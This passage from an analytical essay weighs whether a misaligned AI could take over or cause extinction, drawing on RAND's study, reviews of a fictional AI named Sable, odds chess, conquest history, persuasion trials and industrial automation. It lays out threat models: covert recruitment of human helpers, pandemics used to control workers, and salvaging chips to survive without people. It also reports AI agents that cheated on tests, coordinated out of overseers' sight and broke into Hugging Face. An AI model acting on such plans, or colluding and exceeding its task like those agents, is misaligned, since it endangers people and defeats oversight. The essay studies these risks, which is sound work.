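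Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and this part of their 2026 argument applies more directly to takeover. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, leading AI agents wrote papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced is consistent with this, because a computer could check every step.

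A takeover would be an extremely open-ended task, so if the gap lasts, AIs may be much worse at it than their mathematical results suggest. But these are early tests of systems that are improving quickly, so a gap in 2026 is good evidence about that year's AIs and much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

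In their 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Vermeer and his two colleagues at RAND tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought humans might be too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered to be wiped out, but one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that the team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to.

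The team looked at three threats often regarded as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change. It judged that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone. The explosions could not reach everyone, and even fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, even if people had to move to the poles.

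The team found engineered pathogens and much stronger greenhouse gases harder to dismiss. Vermeer notes that the gas needed would weigh less than the plastic people make each year, and that it could stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. An AI would still have to organise the gas's production without international monitors noticing. The team concluded that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident and that all would be immensely difficult to bring about.

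An AI would need to meet all four of Vermeer's requirements to succeed (the aim, physical control, secret human help and independence from people). He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without intending to, so the study did not show that humanity is safe. He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

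All of this concerns extinction, which is harder to bring about than takeover. Public discussion often fails to distinguish the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that people who give a probability of "doom" may mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. So two people could give very different probabilities while agreeing about what will happen.

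Extinction looks easier after a takeover than before one. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that killing a population is easy, even with simple technology, for someone who already controls it, as past genocides show. An AI in secure control would also have no need to hurry. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but it could search for them for centuries. None of this makes the takeover itself easier, and the RAND team's requirements for secrecy, human help and physical control would be obstacles to that too.

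### Kraus on the obstacles in Sable's way

Jakub Kraus reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare, a law and national security publication. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), he says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

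On the second question, he repeats that intelligence is not the same as power and treats each of Sable's successes as a point where people could have stopped it. Besides better security, he suggests having cheap, fast language models continuously read an AI's memories, emails and other output for signs of a plot. This would make it harder for Sable to scheme, although much of its reasoning is in a form its makers cannot read. Kraus thinks more cautious researchers would have treated the unreadable reasoning as a warning sign.

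Kraus also doubts that Sable could invent new weapons so quickly. He accepts that better simulations and careful use of existing data could speed up research a great deal, but thinks microscopic self-copying factories might still be very hard for an AI that was only moderately superhuman. Kraus quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 fighting a modern army. The cavalry would lose because of the modern army's weapons, so the comparison supports the view that a superintelligence would have overwhelming technology, but not the separate claim that it could win without it.

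Other AIs might also obstruct a takeover. Kraus says that by the time a superintelligence appears, billions of highly capable AI agents could exist alongside billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents loyal, so the agents might join forces against humanity. Kraus thinks alignment could be easier than they suggest, and that even imperfect alignment might prevent widespread collusion. This seems right if the agents have different faults, but they could share faults if thousands of companies used the same few models.

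Kraus's third question is how the world would change before an AI like Sable existed. In the scenario, Galvanic, the company that makes Sable, does no real safety testing, and there are no meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds these assumptions unrealistic now and even less likely in a world with AI as capable as Sable. He expects visible disruptions, such as lost jobs and AI-assisted scams, to alarm the public and lead to stronger rules.

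Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own, which they do not provide. But he doesn't show that the response would be good enough either. The public could become very worried about jobs and scams, and governments could pass laws about both, without anyone improving laboratory security. His objection is most convincing about secrecy, because Sable needs to avoid suspicion for years, and people who already expected AIs to hack and deceive would be quicker to suspect one.

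### Routes that nobody has listed

Vermeer's team examined three threats, and Kraus criticised one fictional plot. A more capable planner might find a way to win that neither considered. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 with a comparison to a hacker. The argument is sound, because showing that three routes are difficult does not show that every route is.

The argument that a smarter AI could find a route to control that we can't foresee is weak evidence that a takeover would succeed. Someone could say the same about any goal, including an impossible one, such as building a machine that runs forever without energy. We can be confident that a strong chess program will beat us without knowing its moves because we have seen the results of many thousands of games. We have no such record of AIs trying to take over societies. To expect an unknown route to exist, we need some other reason to think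 that better planners can usually gain control.

The history of human power is a doubtful guide here too, because an AI might use copies of itself where a human ruler has to persuade or pay other people. MIRI makes a similar point about Davis's animals, arguing that machines can differ from us in speed, memory and the ability to be copied far more than elephants differ from mice. Clever people often fail to gain power, but that is weak evidence about an AI with those advantages. It does show that intelligence alone is not enough for a human, and someone still has to explain which of an AI's differences would make up for that.

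### What would count against the sceptics

Davis doesn't propose a test, but his comparison suggests one. The comparison would look wrong if AIs with no weapons or legal authority repeatedly got money, access or concessions from people who were trying to stop them. If people willingly put an AI in charge, that would be weaker evidence against the comparison, because the AI's power would come from them.

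Narayanan and Kapoor chose some of their predictions to let people check whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. Those predictions would be proved wrong if AI clearly beat trained teams at geopolitical forecasting, or persuaded many people to act against their own interests. They also suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for important tasks. In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues added their tests of open-ended research, which they hope will give early warning if AI begins to automate its own development.

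A failed prediction might not change the overall view that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says the core of the thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, and that no specific impact is essential to it. For example, AI could become excellent at persuasion while institutions still controlled how people used it. To refute the core, someone would have to show capability turning into power despite those institutions.

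Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a low priority. Astronomers could keep measuring the asteroid without affecting its path, whereas some of the evidence about misalignment may come only from building the systems that would be dangerous.

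Vermeer's four requirements are easier to check one at a time. He cites AI systems that developers have already seen scheming and deceiving. An AI that could also run chemical plants, or keep its own computers working without people, would bring his team's scenarios closer.

Kraus's doubts would weaken if AIs from different companies secretly cooperated against their users, or if one generation of AI were suddenly so much more capable than the last that earlier safety methods stopped working. He sets no threshold for either. He also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

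## How far planning and persuasion make up for weaker means

People can test parts of the claim that a better planner can win with weaker means. Chess engines now play masters after giving up a piece, and these games measure how much material skill can make up for, though only in a game with fixed rules. Small forces have sometimes taken over large territories, but these cases are few and differ in many ways at once. Controlled trials measure how far an AI can shift people's opinions in one conversation. How AI agents behave outside planned tests gives some idea of whether they would work together, at least at their present level of ability.

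### Chess without a knight, rook or queen

In odds chess, the stronger player starts with a piece missing. Ordinary engines are not especially good at this because they assume the opponent will reply perfectly, and against perfect replies a player who is a rook down has already lost. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned the game by playing against itself, therefore trained a separate network for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes an early match in which this network played without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, winning 14 games, drawing two and losing two.

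Chess ratings make it possible to compare such results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points means about 91 per cent of the available points. Grandmasters usually have a rating of 2500 or more.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a stricter test than most online games allow. In November 2025, 19 players faced Leela at a Jerusalem chess club. They had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela played at blitz speed (a few seconds a move) on two home computers, one of which ran up to a dozen games at once. In the 31 games that Leela started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, scoring 71 per cent (22 points out of 31). By the formula, that corresponds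 to a lead of about 155 rating points. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela played like someone rated about 2321 who had all their pieces.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds bots, has also reported their matches against some of the best players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost heavily at knight odds, lost by less at rook odds, and drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where players have only a minute or so each. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, he gives a score against Fabiano Caruana that would be lopsided even between players with equal pieces.

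| Leela starts without | Opponent | Speed | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | Blitz | 8½ out of 9 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14 out of 16 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Blitz | 8 out of 10 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Slower games | 1½ out of 4 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes each | 15 out of 18 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | 3 out of the first 7 |
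| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 9½ out of 14 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem | Classical | 22 out of 31 |
| Queen (opponent starts without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | Blitz | 14 out of 34 |

The time limit makes a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang, a grandmaster, won none of his ten blitz games but lost none of the slower ones. The rook-odds bot performs at about 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, nearly 600 points better than it did in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero estimates that a fair match in classical chess would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds or 2600 at knight odds. If the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, the human needs about 100 points more, presumably because memorised openings no longer help.

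In Jerusalem, everyone who beat Leela from a rook up played at 97 per cent accuracy or better, as measured by another engine, and some people lost with over 90 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated and recovered a little material at a time, until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close. The people who beat it mostly did so by simplifying the position.

Skill can make up for only so much of a disadvantage. If Leela gave up enough pieces, a beginner could beat it. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the two blitz speeds before Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won the prize. Kaufman is sure that Leela would do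 noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

### Where the comparison with chess fails

An AI with no factories or weapons would be much further behind than a chess player without a queen. But an AI could hire people, rent computers and break into its opponents' machines, whereas a chess player can never use the opponent's pieces. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, is closer in this respect, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In a contest like that, a small early success can leave the weaker side with more material than its opponent.

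In 2019 an AI called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, so hidden information, which chess lacks, does not by itself protect people from a better player. But it took 10,000 hands to show the AI's advantage clearly, because luck decides many individual hands. An AI might get only one or two attempts at a takeover, so luck could decide the result even if the AI were much more skilled.

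Leela also had a lot of practice. Its odds bots had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and its developers used the results to tune them. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as hacking or negotiation, and simulate others, but its simulations would be only as good as its knowledge of how people and institutions behave under pressure.

The largest difference from chess is that people can change the rules in a real conflict. Nakamura could not add a queen or unplug the computer halfway through a game, but a government that suspected an AI could close networks, call on allies or shut down data centres. Hardware mattered even in Jerusalem, where one game that Leela might well have won ended in a draw because its computer crashed.

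This gives people a strong reason to act early, and an AI a strong reason to keep them from realising they are in a contest. Slowing down and simplifying, which works against Leela, would probably also help a society that suspected an AI of planning against it, but this would be much harder to do if the AI had created an emergency.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argued that three conquests from the early sixteenth century are precedents for an AI takeover. He was responding to a view he had heard from Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and others that a small group would have to outgrow the rest of the world before it could take over.

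The three forces were tiny compared with the populations they faced:

- Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later, he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán.
- Francisco Pizarro had 168 men in 1532 when he ambushed and captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had an army of about 40,000 nearby.
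- Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1510 and 1515, he took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo thinks the Europeans' technology was better but not hugely better, because the scientific and industrial revolutions had not yet happened. Their strategy and diplomacy made up the difference. They succeeded despite knowing very little about the places they invaded and often fighting among themselves. He concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly from a weak starting position. If so, an AI with better plans and somewhat better technology might do the same.

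#### Disease, allies and weapons

Critics reply that other factors, most obviously disease, explain most of the Spanish success. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes smallpox killing thousands of people in Tenochtitlán and badly weakening its army, and gives the epidemic as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. Smallpox may also have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited.

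Kokotajlo answers that disease gave Afonso no such help in Asia. This is true, but Afonso took ports rather than empires, and his ships could supply and defend a port from the sea. He failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea to rival traders. Of the three cases, the one that disease cannot explain is also the one with the smallest prize. (An AI might of course make a disease of its own, as Sable does.)

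A more complicated objection is that the 600 Spaniards did not defeat the Aztecs alone, but with local allies. Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés* notes that Cortés retook the capital in 1521 with new allies after a three-month siege. Those allies brought tens of thousands of fighters, many from Tlaxcala, a state that had been at war with the Aztecs for generations. By number of soldiers, the war could be described as one group of Mexican peoples defeating another with Spanish help.

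But Spain, rather than the allies, ended up ruling Mexico. On this reading, Cortés won because he joined an existing conflict at the right place and made himself the centre of the coalition. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with roughly a thousand men to arrest him. Cortés captured Narváez in a night attack and used promises of gold to persuade most of the men to join him. This supports Kokotajlo's case that a good position can matter more than initial strength. Cortés's success also depended on deep existing divisions among his opponents.

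Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists Spanish firepower and horses among the factors historians stress, along with the boldness of the conquistadors and divisions inside both empires. Together with guns and horses, steel swords and armour gave the Spaniards a technological edge, but not an overwhelming one. The people of Tenochtitlán defended themselves effectively until disease and the siege wore them down. In June 1520, they drove Cortés out of the city and killed several hundred of his men.

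#### What three successes can prove

Kokotajlo chose three expeditions that succeeded, so his examples show that such conquests are possible, but not how often they succeed. Narváez led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, with similar weapons and horses, and only four of them ever got back to Spanish territory. A proper estimate would count all expeditions of this kind, and would probably show that conquest by a few hundred men usually fails.

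The Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. They had more experience of this kind of war, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's method of seizing the ruler. The conquests are therefore evidence about position, surprise and modest technological advantages, and only indirectly about intelligence. Kokotajlo could say that this strengthens his argument, because an AI might have all of these advantages and also be a better planner. A sceptic could say that luck explains much of the outcome, and that a better planner would not necessarily be luckier.

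Cortés won the war partly because a large state backed him, but that state was also strong enough to take control from him afterwards. The Spanish crown saw his wealth and popularity as a threat and reduced his power. An AI working with a government or a company could end up in a similar position.

### How far AI can change people's minds

An AI without robots would need people to do things for it, as Cortés needed people to fight for him. Researchers have mostly studied how much a conversation with an AI changes someone's political opinions, which is easier to measure than whether an AI can get people to act.

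*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trials so far. In three experiments, 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.

Combining the methods that worked best shifted opinions by about 16 points, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. If the 16-point shift faded at the same rate, about 6 points would be left.

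Larger models persuaded people better, but a tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 points. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says developers can train very small models to be as persuasive as huge ones. The most effective models gave people a lot of information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

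These results fit badly with the idea that persuasive power rises steeply with general intelligence. They do not rule it out, because all the models were far from superintelligent, and a superintelligence might use methods that none of them tried.

People also seem harder to persuade when they have already taken sides. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises a trial published in *Nature*, in which more than 2,000 people talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot that favoured Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. A shift of that size could matter in a close election if it lasted and occurred in enough people, but most of those voters presumably still preferred Trump.

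### From an opinion to a costly act

Participants in the trials risked nothing by moving a slider on a screen. They were not asked to do anything like hiding a server, stealing a password or lying to the police, which could lose them their jobs or their freedom. Most had also agreed to talk with an AI and had no reason to suspect it of plotting. The trials are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit loyal helpers, and they do not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of persuasion.

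The averages could also mislead in the other direction, since an AI would not need to persuade the average person. If it talks with 100 million people and needs 100 who will knowingly break the law for it, it has to win over only one in a million. We can infer almost nothing about whether those people exist from an average shift of 4 or 16 points.

Among a large number of users, at least a few would probably act on an AI's encouragement to commit violence. In 2021, a 19-year-old entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot companion that had encouraged him. He was seriously mentally ill and the chatbot had no plan of its own, so the case shows only that such people exist, not that an AI could reliably find them or get useful work from them.

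Every attempt to recruit someone also risks exposure. If one in 100,000 of the people in the example reported the conversation, there would be 1,000 reports for 100 helpers. The AI could reduce this risk by first testing people with harmless requests, as human recruiters do. The ratio of recruits to reports matters most, and no published trial has measured it.

An AI could instead hire people without telling them the purpose, as Sable does with most of its helpers. Such helpers will do an ordinary job for ordinary wages, but they may stop when the job becomes dangerous or the news makes them suspicious. The Tlaxcalans stayed with Cortés through a long siege because they wanted the Aztecs to lose. An AI that needed people to take similar risks would have to find a cause they already believed in or an enemy they already had.

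### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An AI's allies could also be other AIs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined how the agents came to do this.

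OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other through a shared system for installing software. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the exercises.

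Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, but they quickly divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who passed on parts of them. Some agents recruited others and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack soon joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

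The incident is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that many AIs would work together, since before July 2026 someone could reasonably have guessed that agents in separate tests would ignore one another or report the cheating. But these agents all came from one company, and many had the same problem to solve, so they could easily agree. The incident is much weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies, with different users and instructions, would join forces.

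The agents' planning was impressive and badly mistaken. They could already produce answers that would have passed their exercises, but they didn't use them because they believed the scoring system would check their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, and attacked another company in the process. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. The chess engine Leela never makes this kind of mistake, because its input always shows where every piece is. Adding more agents would not help an AI planning a takeover if they all shared the same wrong guess.

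The agents also could not sustain the attack. It faded on 12 July, when many of their runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. The agents had tools, numbers and a shared aim, but they depended on computers that OpenAI controlled to keep running.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. They describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The main events are clear, but the exact counts may be a little off.

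#### Two readings of the incident

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that the break-in was mainly a security failure and that known methods would have prevented it. They also point out that the agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. They think this supports the expectation that AI will become more dangerous gradually, with warnings along the way.

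They also concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as hacking. Their earlier argument that intelligence does not easily turn into control relied partly on people restricting what an AI could reach. At OpenAI, people failed to do this with the methods they already had.

The agents' motives do not fit a takeover plot very well. A month before the break-in, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) described agents that routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete hard tasks. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face attack looks like a much larger case of agents misbehaving to complete a task, since they were trying to pass a test. This is some comfort, but an agent that breaks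 into a company to improve its test score could presumably seek money or computers if they helped with another task.

METR later reviewed a related judgement by a different company, Anthropic, which had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to have good aims, and they considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

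METR's review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the process. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

If METR is right, people were safe from Anthropic's models in mid-2026 largely because those models could not yet have carried out a catastrophic plan. That is good evidence that the planning ability of the time did not make up for the lack of other means. It does not show that later models will be equally limited, and given METR's doubts about detection, people might not notice when a model becomes able to carry out such a plan.

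## Whether an AI could do without human workers

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could work only while OpenAI's computers kept running them. An AI that fought all of humanity would also depend on computers, and people run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines that keep those computers running. If it killed those people, it might stop working within weeks or years. A winning position therefore requires either the ability to maintain and replace its power supply, chips and machines without human labour, or people who will go on doing that work.

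### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Yudkowsky described losing to a superintelligence as at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that the AI would not win in that case either. The AI gets its electricity from a grid with countless parts that can break, and people make and fit the replacements. Its chips also wear out, and AI Impacts puts their lifespan at about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with steps scattered across the world and only a few key companies at each. Engineers learn much of the work on the job and never write it down, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

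A superintelligence might work all this out for itself. AI Impacts accepts that, but says an AI that had never made a chip would be risking its future on untested skills. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because dexterity isn't enough to run a chip factory. Most people have the dexterity and still couldn't do it.

The AI could practise first, but people would be more likely to notice. AI Impacts thinks it is much easier to tell whether an AI is making semiconductors than whether it is lying about its aims. The AI could also force or persuade the existing experts to keep working, but it would then need all the relevant people, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a few helpers it chose.

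AI Impacts also considers an AI that doesn't mind destroying itself. Some human murderers kill themselves, so such an AI remains a danger. But an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

The point about practice assumes that the AI must practise in secret. If chip makers and power companies automate their own plants, an AI can learn the work openly while its customers pay for it. One commenter also complained that the argument never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions.

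### Salvaged chips and solar panels

One way an AI could do without human workers is salvage. Suppose everyone dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. The AI doesn't need the grid. Its robots collect chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each chip they get running holds another copy of the AI. The robots can repair each other and build more robots from scrap. They needn't be sophisticated, since students have built cheap robots without fingers that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control.

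Solar panels can last about 30 years. Many home systems switch themselves off when the grid fails, but a resourceful electrician could get around that with car batteries and spare parts, and so could the AI. It could also make its chips last longer by keeping them cool and free of dust.

The AI would then have decades to rebuild chip production, and it could use simpler methods than people do. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which requires very complex machines but is fast enough to be profitable. An electron beam can draw finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but far too slowly for a company that sells chips in bulk. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slow speed by running warehouses full of these machines.

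Salvage is a good answer to the claim that an AI would necessarily stop running when the grid failed, but the example gives the AI a very favourable start because it fits on one chip and already has its own power. An AI spread across large data centres would have to move to independent power before unattended generators failed, perhaps within days or weeks. Even a successful recovery from two robots would be slow, and one early accident could end it. An AI with long-term goals would presumably prefer to wait until it had more robots.

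### Why a pandemic cannot replace factories

Self-copying molecular machines matter in Yudkowsky's argument because they give the AI its own industry. Until it has one, killing the people who keep its computers running makes no sense. People who find such machines far-fetched sometimes suggest a pandemic as a more believable way for an AI to win, but a virus could not give the AI an industry. A closer substitute for the machines would be algae that an AI had redesigned to build computing hardware.

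In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the fictional AI Sable relies on human workers until it has robots to replace them. It keeps most people alive, and the survivors of its pandemic, many of whom depend on its treatments, run the power stations, make the chips and build the robots.

A more brutal AI could use medicine to control a smaller workforce. It might release a disease that its drugs could suppress but not cure, give the drugs only to useful and obedient workers, and let everyone else die. Whether this would work depends on how many workers the AI needed. A few thousand technicians could not run today's chip industry, because they would also need miners, chemical plants, transport and food.

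### How many people an AI needs

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposed in January 2026 that forecasters watch for what she calls a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. This is a stricter test than keeping existing machines running, because the AIs would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from the wafers, and build the data centres and power plants to run those chips. They would also need to find substitutes when materials ran short.

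Cotra's test depends on what people have installed as well as on what AIs can do. Suppose AIs could run every power station, but people still ran most of them. If those people were gone, the AIs might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra expects such gaps to close quickly, because AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether the few people still involved can be replaced.

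In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AIs will pass this test. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

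Lee bases his view largely on robots he has reported on. Six years before the discussion, he saw small delivery robots that worked well on pavements and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks human-like robots will take even longer, because they break and lack the touch and precise control of a human hand. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable robots.

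Lee also thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on the workers' unwritten knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that future AIs may be much better at learning an unfamiliar job by trial and error. Her first answer depends on companies doing this training before the AI loses its human experts. Otherwise, the AI has to learn the work while its existing chips are failing.

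Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She would like someone to map the whole process and track how that number falls. If the number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, an AI could rely on a small group of coerced or willing people. Lee doubts that thousands will be enough, even when robots do most of the work. In many jobs, a robot might do 99 per cent of the work and a person the rest, but if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, that person has to be in Chile.

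An AI could perhaps rule people while still needing their labor. Lee imagines a society in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, although he doubts the workers would put up with it. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could keep firm control of the world while depending on people for important physical tasks.

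Human rulers have always depended on workers, and some very unpopular ones have kept power for decades. Workers have leverage only if enough of them stop at once, and an AI that read their messages and controlled their pay could make that very hard to organise. But a strike by electricity workers could shut down data centres within hours, and tens of millions of workers in many countries would be difficult to watch and replace. An AI that depended on human workers might control the world but would remain at risk until it had automated the most essential jobs.

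### Forethought's industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, who also wrote about AI-enabled coups, describe how this automation might happen. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that once AI can do most mental work, physical production could start to feed on itself, with robot factories building more and better robot factories. They expect this to begin later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to go more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI at once, whereas building millions of robots takes years. They divide the process into three phases:

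1. **AI-directed human labour.** People do the physical work while AIs watch through cameras, advise each worker and plan production. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones could double it again. The product is 12, which they round to about ten times today's output.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots and other machines take over the remaining physical jobs, including making more robots. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, because a whole network of factories does the copying.
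3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build a wide range of things, and they can multiply faster because small objects take less time to make. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call this phase atomically precise manufacturing.

In the first phase, an AI may plan the whole economy but still depend completely on human workers for physical labor. It becomes self-sufficient in the second phase, before it has any molecular machines.

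Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with plentiful AI labour and today's physical technology, the number of robots could at first double about once a year. One of their methods uses US manufacturing, whose physical capital is worth about twice the value it adds in a year. If factories put everything they produced into new factories, they would therefore double in roughly two years. Better management by AI might shorten this. Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, until their number doubled in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and are not very confident in its methods.

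In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar starting speed from more detailed data. He used US government tables that record what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, and von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. He found that an economy in which robots and chips replace workers could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

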